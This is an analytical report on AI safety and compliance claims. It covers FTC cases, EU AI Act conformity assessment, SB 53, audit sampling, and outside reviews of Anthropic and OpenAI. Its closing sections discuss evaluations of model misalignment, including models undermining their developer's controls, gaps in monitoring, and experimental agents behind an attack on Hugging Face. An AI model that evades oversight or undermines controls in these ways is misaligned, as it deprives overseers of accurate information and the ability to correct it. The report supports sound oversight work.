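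The rules called for MORSECORP to assess itself, and the case against it would have been much weaker if it had reported the new score promptly. An AI developer that tells a federal agency it meets a contract's security requirements takes on a similar risk. Even if its own engineers did the assessment in good faith, they may later learn that it was wrong, and the whistleblower's share gives them a reason to report the error.

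### The Rytr reversal and FTC policy in 2026

In December 2025 the FTC set aside a 2024 order that had banned Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, from offering a service that generated customer reviews. The FTC had argued that Rytr gave its users the means to deceive people, the same theory it had used against the environmental certifier Tested Green.

The new leadership concluded that the complaint had not described a violation and that the order was an undue burden on AI innovation. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which supplying others with the means of deception can still be illegal:

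- A company supplies deceptive marketing material, which sellers then use on their customers.
- The product or service is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use it to break the law.

Rytr's tool had honest uses, such as drafting a genuine review, and the complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false one. The reversal would give little protection to a firm that sold AI safety badges without checking the buyers, because the badge itself would be deceptive marketing material.

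The FTC's decision to set aside its final order against Rytr was the first action under a White House plan that tells the agency to review all its final orders, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, so it may set aside others. But the FTC retreated from policing AI tools more than from policing claims about them. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) gives the same interpretation. When it set the order aside, the FTC promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. It had also finalised the accessiBe and Workado orders under the same chairman.

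The FTC continued to bring such cases in 2026. It alleged that Cox Media Group and two other firms had deceived their business customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". The firms agreed to pay $930,000 in total, and the FTC (2026) finalised orders against them in August.

Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that, under a policy statement the FTC proposed in 2026, companies that "alter or steer" their models' outputs to comply with state AI laws risk deceiving consumers. Under this reading, the FTC could pursue a developer for what it did to comply with a state's rules, and not only for exaggerating its compliance. The statement was only a proposal, and a company might reduce the risk by telling users about the changes.

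### Which part of the claim was false

The table compares the cases by the part of the claim that the authorities objected to.

| Company | What was allegedly wrong | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| accessiBe | The result: many sites did not meet the guidelines. The reviewers were not independent either. | $1 million; evidence for future claims |
| Evolv | The result, and the independence of the tester | Evidence for future claims; some schools could cancel |
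| IntelliVision | The evidence: no adequate tests of accuracy or bias | Testing before future claims |
| Workado | The scope: the model was trained for academic text only | Evidence for future claims; notice to customers |
| Pieces Technologies | The result: the error rate was probably inaccurate | Disclosure of definitions and methods, or an outside audit |
| Global Predictions | The firm's status: it was not the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | $175,000 |
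| MORSECORP | The result: its own security score was far too high | $4.6 million |

None of these disputes was about the status of the document behind a claim. accessiBe exaggerated its compliance with WCAG, which was a real standard set by an outside body, and MORSECORP's requirements came from the government.

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have acted against an AI company for calling its own safety framework a standard. The nearest cases are the FTC's orders against paint companies that awarded themselves environmental seals, and California's suit against OpenAI, which concerns assurances about how the company tested its models.

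Regulators have understandable reasons to avoid cases about the word "standard". "Company standard" is a legitimate term, many frameworks are not advertisements, and a regulator with limited staff will prefer a case about a product failure, such as a scanner that missed a knife, to a dispute over what a word means. A case would also need proof of what buyers think the word means. For implied claims, the FTC sometimes requires evidence from outside the advertisement that reasonable consumers understand them in the way it alleges. A survey could show business customers a trust page with the words "certified to our safety standard" and ask who they think wrote the standard and who checked the product.

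## Claims of compliance with AI laws

General laws against deception apply to any product. Newer AI laws create duties that companies can claim to meet, and a few also regulate such claims. The broadest AI law is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans some uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems and requires much less of most others. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules.

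A claim that a product is "EU AI Act compliant" can refer to dozens of duties or almost none, depending on the product. Calling it "EU AI Act certified" is usually wrong, because the Act provides no official certificate for most systems.

### Who assesses a high-risk system

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems. These include systems for eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, is responsible for the assessment. In some cases the provider must involve a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated.

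The table combines the main provision, taken from the European Commission's online copy of *Article 43*, with the changes in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| System | Who assesses it | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications and chooses to assess the system itself | 2 December 2027 |
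| The other seven areas in Annex III | The provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | Depends on the law for that product; often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| Everything else, including most chatbots | No conformity assessment | Not applicable |

A provider that assesses its own system makes a self-declaration, but it must follow a procedure set by law, called internal control. According to *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, the provider first verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. Finally, it verifies that it designed and developed the system as the documentation describes.

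A notified body goes further by assessing the quality management system and the technical documentation itself. It can also carry out its own tests and, as a last resort, demand access to the trained model.

A provider of hiring software can't opt for assessment by a notified body to get an official certificate under the EU AI Act, because the procedure for its area doesn't involve one. A consultant's check of the software against the Act may be worth paying for, but the consultant's certificate has no special status under the Act. The claim "EU AI Act certified" would be false if customers took it to mean an official certificate, and most customers probably would.

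Providers also make the first judgement about whether the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply, so "not high-risk under the AI Act" is another self-declaration. If a tool falls within Annex III but the provider thinks it poses no significant risk of harm, the provider can treat it as not high-risk. The provider must document its reasoning and register the tool in an EU database, but it doesn't need anyone's approval first.

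### What the CE mark will mean

The provider of a high-risk system has to sign a declaration of conformity and apply the CE mark. The mark is the provider's statement that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and any other EU law that requires the mark for that product. Software can display the mark digitally. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark.

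The CE mark on a hiring tool will mean that the provider has checked its own work and accepts legal responsibility for the result. This gives some assurance, since a provider that breaks its obligations risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But no authority awards the CE mark, so a company that advertises its tool as "CE certified" would wrongly imply that someone else had certified it.

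EU law allows the CE mark only on products for which some law requires it, so an ordinary chatbot shouldn't have one. A CE mark also doesn't necessarily show compliance with the AI Act. A diagnostic device on sale in December 2026 may well have the mark, but it refers to the law on medical devices and not to the AI Act's high-risk requirements, which won't apply to such devices until August 2028.

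A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless it continues to learn after release and the provider documented the change in advance.

### When a standard gives a presumption of conformity

A provider can choose how to meet the Act's requirements, but if it follows a harmonised standard, authorities must presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Authorities can still show that the product does not conform, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the burden of proof shifts to them.

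A harmonised standard gives this presumption only after several steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards organisations.
2. Their committees draft a standard and approve it.
3. They publish the standard, with an annex that matches its clauses to the requirements in the law.
4. The Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law.
5. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

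A company that follows the standard is not presumed to comply with the law until the fifth step, even if the final text is already on sale.

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, CEN's counterpart for electrical technology, for standards to support the AI Act. The organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Their first standard under the request, EN 18286 on quality management systems, came out in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October.

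EN 18286 was still the only cited standard in late October. Standards on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, among other subjects, were in development. A provider may assess a biometric system, such as one for face recognition, without an outside assessor only if it has applied harmonised standards, or official substitutes called common specifications, for the requirements on the system itself. EN 18286 covers the provider's management system, so applying it does not meet this condition.

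The presumption gives a committee's text considerable legal weight, so it matters who took part in drafting it. According to the European Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman's inquiry, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about how transparent and inclusive the drafting was. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, has now asked the Commission for more transparency, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026). Her request does not affect the legal standing of EN 18286.

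### What companies can truthfully claim in December 2026

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them, partly because the standards were late and partly because member states had been slow to set up authorities and assessment arrangements.

Other parts of the Act already apply. The first bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models followed in August 2025. On 2 August 2026 the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act along with new transparency rules, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports. These rules require companies, for example, to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless this is obvious. Since 2 December, the Act has also banned systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Generators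 already on the market in August had until the same date to start marking their output as artificial.

The Omnibus lets notified bodies that already assess medical devices and other regulated products check the AI requirements too, if they have shown the necessary competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for products begin. Biometric systems need a body designated under the Act, and the official list of codes for what each body may assess dates only from July 2026. It is unclear whether any country had designated a body for biometrics by early December. A vendor that claims to have a notified body's certificate should be able to name the body, and buyers can look it up in NANDO, the Commission's public database.

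| Claim in December 2026 | Can it be true? |
|---|---|
| "Our chatbot meets the AI Act's transparency rules" | Yes, and a customer can check part of it by opening the chatbot. |
| "Our quality management system follows EN 18286:2026" | Yes. The reader still needs to know who checked. |
| "We are preparing our hiring tool for the 2027 requirements" | Yes, although it is hard to disprove. |
| "Our hiring tool is EU AI Act compliant" | Only in the sense that it breaks no rule now in force. Most readers will think it meets the high-risk requirements. |
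| "Our hiring tool is EU AI Act certified" | No, if it means an official certificate. |

The hiring tool in the fourth row may never have to meet the high-risk requirements. If the vendor puts the tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the vendor can keep selling the same type and model afterwards, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, however, have to comply by August 2030. For years, therefore, legal sale in the EU will not show that a tool meets the AI Act's high-risk requirements. In 2028, for example, two competing tools could both be on sale lawfully although only one had gone through a conformity assessment.

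For consumer products, the EU directive that restricted sustainability labels also bans traders from presenting legal requirements as a distinctive feature of their product when those requirements apply to every product in the category. Advertising a product as "the EU AI Act compliant chatbot" may break this rule, even if the claim is true, if every competing chatbot has to meet the same requirements.

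### How sellers described the first standard

Organisations that sell standards and audits had a commercial reason to announce EN 18286 quickly. BSI's press release of 23 July, *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), describes the standard as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". The Commission did not cite the standard until almost 12 weeks later. CEN-CENELEC's announcement that summer, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), correctly said that the Commission was expected to publish the reference later in the year.

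The citation in October fixed the timing problem with BSI's phrase, but the phrase is still too broad. It covers the whole Act, while the presumption of conformity applies only to the quality management system that Article 17 requires. A provider could follow EN 18286 perfectly and still sell a system that is too inaccurate to be legal.

BSI's wording was much better the next day, when *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) presented the standard as support for managing AI systems "in line with Article 17". BSI helped to write the standard and certainly knows how harmonised standards work, so the first version looks like a press release whose qualifications were cut in editing. Still, a start-up that copied the earlier sentence onto its trust page would have been making a false claim, and could have cited BSI as a reputable source for it.

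*EN 18286* (2026), from the certification company SGS, connects the standard with "EU AI Act readiness", which is a weaker claim than compliance. The wording is fair for a standard that helps companies prepare. As a claim about a product, though, "AI Act ready" has no fixed meaning, and a vendor could use it after very little preparation.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

Companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate want it to count towards compliance with the AI Act. The European Commission says the standard's goals and definitions "are not aligned with" the quality management system that the Act requires, which is why it asked for a new standard. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees much of the Act, had already pointed to the mismatch in May 2024.

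ISO/IEC 42001 serves the organisation's own objectives, while the Act's quality management system is meant to ensure that a particular product meets legal requirements protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. A bank might reasonably accept a 5% error rate in a loan model because the errors cost it little, but the legal requirements are also meant to protect the people who were wrongly refused.

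Even if the two management systems matched perfectly, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not establish compliance with the Act, because the Act also sets requirements for the AI system itself, which the audit does not assess. A certified company can still save work by reusing much of the material in its risk assessments and records, so it can reasonably tell customers that its ISO/IEC 42001 system gives it a head start on the AI Act.

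BSI's July press release describes EN 18286 as a standard that "aligns with" ISO/IEC 42001. This has some basis because the two standards overlap, but an organization certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could easily take it to mean that it also meets EN 18286.

### What signing the code of practice shows

No harmonised standards exist for general-purpose models, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. Developers can instead sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for the most capable models.

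A company that signs the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice publicly commits to its measures. The European Commission has judged the code adequate, so a company that follows it can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. Other companies must show in another way that they meet the same legal duties. Signatures are easy to verify because the Commission publishes a list of signatories. It also helps to check which chapters a company signed, since xAI signed only the one on safety and security.

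Signing the code does not show that a company keeps its commitments, and nobody audits the company before adding it to the list of signatories. Following the code does not create a presumption of conformity either. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, such codes have "limited legal effect", and the code itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory can accurately write "We have signed the safety and security chapter of the code", but not "We comply with the AI Act, as our signature on the code shows".

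Some of the commitments are unclear about what a company must do to keep them. Commitment 8, for example, covers who at a company is responsible for managing severe risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published more than a year after the code, examines how to interpret it. Signatories have to allocate four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is effective. The report focuses on this measure because it most needs clarification, and offers a detailed checklist. Until companies and regulators agree on an interpretation, two signatories could organise themselves quite differently and both honestly claim to follow Commitment 8.

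### California's rule on developers' statements

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches a list of subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors and its protection of model weights. The first subject listed is how the company incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law does not specify which standards to use or require the company to meet any of them in full, but having to explain how it incorporates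 them could make a company more careful with phrases like "aligned with ISO/IEC 42001".

California does not approve the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires. A developer can say that it has published the required framework, but calling it a "California-approved safety framework" would be an overclaim.

SB 53 also bans two kinds of materially false or misleading statement:

- A developer may not mislead people about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk.
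- A large developer may not mislead people about whether it has implemented its framework or complies with it.

Neither ban applies to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a spokeswoman announces that the company finished every test its framework requires, relying on an internal report that later turns out to be wrong. She and the company have a good defence, unless the safety team had told her the day before that two tests were still running.

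The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a developer that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the biggest companies it is a negligible share. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that misleads people about catastrophic risk breaks the law but doesn't face this fine.

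The good-faith exception does not cover breaking the framework, which is a separate violation. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI and the Midas Project read the same rule differently. In such a dispute, a company that sincerely believed a reasonable reading might avoid a penalty for claiming compliance, but could still be penalized for not complying if a court preferred the other reading.

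As of early December 2026, no court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53 for a misleading statement. California's November suit against OpenAI over the company's assurances about testing could still show how the state's judges treat a developer's safety promises.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is similar. The legislature first passed a version with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that cut the fines and brought it much closer to California's law. By contrast, the AI Act's penalty for misleading information, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, covers what a company tells the authorities but not what it tells the public.

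| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act, Article 99(5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Public or private statements about catastrophic risk or the company's framework | False statements by large frontier developers | Replies to requests from national authorities or notified bodies |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover |
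| Who can act | State attorney general | State attorney general | National authorities |
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |

Under the AI Act, the maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts for a large company and the lower for a small or medium-sized one. A developer with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €20 million for a misleading reply, and a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could face one of up to €100,000. The AI Office can impose the same fines on companies whose systems it supervises. A separate article raises the maximum to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers of general-purpose models that mislead the Commission.

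Article 99(5) would not cover a trust page with a false "EU AI Act certified" badge, because nobody requested that information. Consumer law might, if the product is for consumers. The article would apply if an authority asked for the certificate and the company sent a consultant's letter that it described as official. The European rule protects the information regulators receive better than California's market-wide ban does, because its fines are large enough for a big company to notice, but it leaves most public overclaims to other laws. No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 99(5) so far.

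### Do penalties encourage vaguer promises?

A law that punishes developers for breaking or misdescribing their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less and to use vaguer terms. Suppose one developer's framework requires 200 hours of testing by outside experts before each release, and another's requires "appropriate" testing. If the first developer runs 190 hours and announces that it followed its framework, it risks a penalty. The second can run 20 hours and make the same announcement with little risk of one.

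There is little evidence yet on whether AI laws are leading companies to make their frameworks vaguer. Companies were already doing so before California's governor signed SB 53. In August 2025, for example, xAI softened its promise to notify law enforcement. Anthropic loosened many of its commitments in February 2026, the month after the law took effect, but it gave other reasons, and explanations unrelated to the law fit just as well.

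SB 53 does limit how far a company can retreat from its commitments. A framework has to cover all the required subjects, so a large developer can't delete its section on outside assessors. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and its justification within 30 days, which journalists and competitors can then quote. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies whatever the framework says. A company with a vague framework would still risk a penalty if it told the public that its model could not help anyone build a biological weapon while its own tests suggested otherwise.

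These limits mostly prevent companies from staying silent or lying. A company with a weak approach can easily satisfy a requirement to "describe how you approach" a subject, and the law sets no minimum number of hours or acceptable failure rate. The good-faith exception makes specific statements less risky, but it doesn't cover breaches, so a specific promise in the framework is still a legal risk. Legislators could reduce that risk by extending the exception to small breaches that a company discloses promptly. Anthropic's late round of tests would be a good candidate, since a fine would mainly have discouraged the company from setting deadlines.

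## What outside verification can and cannot catch

Penalties for false claims work only if somebody can detect them. A buyer can detect some overclaims in five minutes, but others take a team of specialists several months inside the company. The table lists common overclaims and the easiest check that could expose each one.

| Possible overclaim | Check | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
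| A draft or private document presented as a formal standard | The standards body's online catalogue | Minutes | Whether the rules are strict and whether the company follows them |
| A certificate that has lapsed or never existed | IAF CertSearch | Minutes | Careless audits, unaccredited certificates and SOC 2 reports |
| A certificate stretched to cover other products | The scope statement on the certificate | An email and some careful reading | Changes to the product since the audit |
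| An audit that hardly took place | A second examiner's review of the evidence | Days or weeks of skilled work per report | Reports outside the sample, and good forgeries |
| "We follow our own safety framework" | Access to internal records and staff | Often hundreds of thousands of dollars | Records the company holds back, and weak rules |

### Looking up documents and certificates

ISO's catalogue gives the type and current stage of each document. At stage 30 a committee is still discussing a draft, at stage 40 the draft goes to an enquiry vote, and at stage 60 the standard is published. A buyer who reads that a vendor is "aligned with" a numbered ISO document can check whether that document is finished. A company's own framework won't appear in the catalogue, and its absence is useful evidence if the company has been calling it an international standard.

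CertSearch works in a similar way for certificates. A buyer who sees an ISO/IEC 42001 badge on a trust page can search for the vendor and compare the record with the badge. The exact legal name matters because a certificate held by a parent company may not cover a subsidiary. According to ISO, buyers can also check certificates in bulk or connect the database to their own software. A bank with 2,000 suppliers could recheck them all monthly and notice when a certificate lapsed.

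A vendor may be telling the truth even if the search finds nothing. Its certifier may be unaccredited, or the certificate may be listed under another name. The search is also unlikely to show AIUC-1 certificates, because no outside accreditation body backs them.

Even a perfect match proves only that an accredited certifier issued the certificate. It says nothing about how hard the auditor looked.

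### Re-examining a sample of reports

Sham audits, such as those that Delve's accusers allege, are harder to find because the paperwork looks normal, so someone has to check the evidence behind it. Doing this for every report would cost too much, but checking a random sample is fairly cheap and can reveal a widespread problem.

If 5% of a large set of reports are fabricated, and a second examination always recognises a fabrication, then examining 60 reports drawn at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Each report has a 95% chance of being genuine, so the chance that all 60 are genuine is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. These probabilities are nearly the same whether the set contains 10,000 reports or 100,000.

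If the examiners recognise only half of the fabrications they sample, their chance of finding one falls from 95% to 78%. The chance also falls when fraud is rarer. If 1% of reports are fabricated, a sample of 60 has a 45% chance of including a fabrication, and the examiners would need to sample about 300 reports to raise that to 95%.

Re-examining a sample of reports is much more likely to catch repeated lapses than a single one. If examiners draw 60 reports out of 10,000, an auditor who fabricates one report has a 0.6% chance of having it re-examined, while an auditor who fabricates 200 has about a 70% chance of having at least one re-examined. The examiners could then go through the rest of that auditor's work.

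The cost per report can be small. At $5,000 each, re-examining the sample of 60 would cost $300,000, or $30 for each of the 10,000 reports. Legal access is a harder problem than cost, because SOC 2 reports and the working papers behind them are confidential. The accountants' peer reviewers have this access to accounting firms, but a suspicious customer does not.

### The experiment with auditors in Gujarat

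The best-known experiment on private auditors, conducted in the Indian state of Gujarat, included re-examination. The state required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the environmental regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as AI vendors do today.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative. They took 473 plants and assigned 233 of them at random to a new system for two years, while the others kept the old one. The new system had three main features:

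- *Random assignment.* The plant no longer chose its auditor.
- *Central payment.* Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool, set high enough to pay for a real audit.
- *Back-checks.* Independent technical staff returned to a random selection of plants soon after the audit and measured the same pollutants again.

In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

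The old system produced almost no usable information. Its auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in factory smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the readings they reported were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors.

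The plants then cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report. The regulator's power to order plants to close probably mattered, because an accurate report changes little if nobody acts on it.

The researchers introduced the three features together, so the experiment does not show how well each would work alone. AI auditors would also have trouble copying the back-checks exactly. A second technician can measure the same chimney again, but two teams testing a model for dangerous abilities may get different results because one is better at eliciting them.

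AI auditing has adopted little of this so far. No developer accepts an auditor chosen at random, and there is no common pool to pay auditors. Some assessors refuse payment from the company they assess, which removes one of the incentives that corrupted the Gujarat audits, but they still need that company's permission to assess it. Back-checking is the part that has been adopted most. The accounting profession has told its peer reviewers to compare several SOC 2 reports from one firm, and outside groups now review some developers' own risk reports, though nobody routinely checks those groups.

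### The January 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues made the most detailed proposal for a stronger system in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They want independent auditors to verify leading developers' safety and security claims, using secure access to non-public information. They argue that publishing more documents cannot replace these audits, because many of the relevant details are confidential for good reasons and require expertise to interpret.

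The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level gives auditors all the access of the previous level, plus more.

| Level | Length | Access | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its programming interface, its written reasoning, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
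| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's internals, training logs, incident records, interviews across departments | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years | All models, training data and safety decisions, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections, unannounced visits by several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

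Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their cost figures are loose estimates. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered the two highest levels not yet feasible, but thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

The levels would make the word "audited" much more precise. At AAL-1, an auditor might write that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor could write that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. A press office could describe either finding as "independently audited for safety", but readers could see from the accompanying level how much the auditors had checked.

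The paper also warns about "abstraction errors", in which a correct finding about one part of a company gives a false impression of the whole. For instance, an auditor may examine the well-guarded public version of a model while staff use a version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. This is the familiar scope problem, except that even the auditor may not know what was left out. For the same reason, the paper calls for findings to lapse automatically when the facts they depend on change.

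Verification is also of little use when claims are trivial. A developer that promises only to "consider" the risks of each model could pass even a flawless audit by producing the minutes of one meeting. If auditors only verified companies' own claims, this developer would look better than one that narrowly missed a demanding target.

The proposal therefore gives auditors a second task, evaluating a company's systems and practices against its policies, the law and the industry's best practices. Auditors should also be able to choose their own measures of success. This helps only to the extent that those other sources contain demanding rules. California's law sets no minimum amount of testing, and the median framework scored 18% in SaferAI's evaluation. An auditor who wants a stricter benchmark will often have to invent one and defend it to the client.

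Brundage and colleagues propose supervising the auditors through an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw their accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods before moving to or from a developer. At AAL-3, somebody other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit, as in Gujarat. Many of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that could sell or carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC. They know the work well, but they also stand to gain if governments and customers demand more of it.

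### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has done the most to show what a review of a developer's safety claims can find. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with how Anthropic had reached it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but other evidence had since appeared.

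A certificate shows only a pass or a fail, so it could not record the result "right conclusion, inadequate evidence," which is more informative than either.

METR's October review covered the section of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. Their main reason was the models' limited abilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

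The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning but not the facts it relied on. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It used neither right, and METR made only small changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Still, a veto weakens a set of published reviews even if the company never uses it, because readers can't tell a company that passed every review from one that blocked the unfavorable ones.

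In November METR published two more documents, this time after working inside Anthropic. In one of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Access to the evidence thus let an outsider publicly question Anthropic's judgement with an authority that no reader of its policy could have had.

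The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the drawback of this access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but for much of the argument they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. Relying on METR is an improvement if it is independent and competent, and makes it more important to establish whether it is.

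### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The November work was an early example of "embedded" assessment, in which outside staff work on a developer's premises with its internal tools. In September, Anthropic's chief executive promised such assessors "employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise. Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR had started to receive this access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic gave up its veto over the team's publications but can still require redactions.

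OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Eleven weeks for the November assessment | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December |
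| Subject | How far AI is speeding up AI research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour |
| Company's rights over publication | Can redact non-public information; no veto | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

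The terms for Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) let Apollo publicly explain the limits of the work. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This seems a workable compromise for technical facts, but it is a poor fit for complaints about pressure or cut corners, which employees are more likely to mention than to write down.

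Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's conditions. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI pays for computing. OpenAI approves individual Transluce staff members and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI declines. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The most serious restriction is a ban on publishing results about internal-only models, which would probably have covered the experimental agents behind the July attack on Hugging Face.

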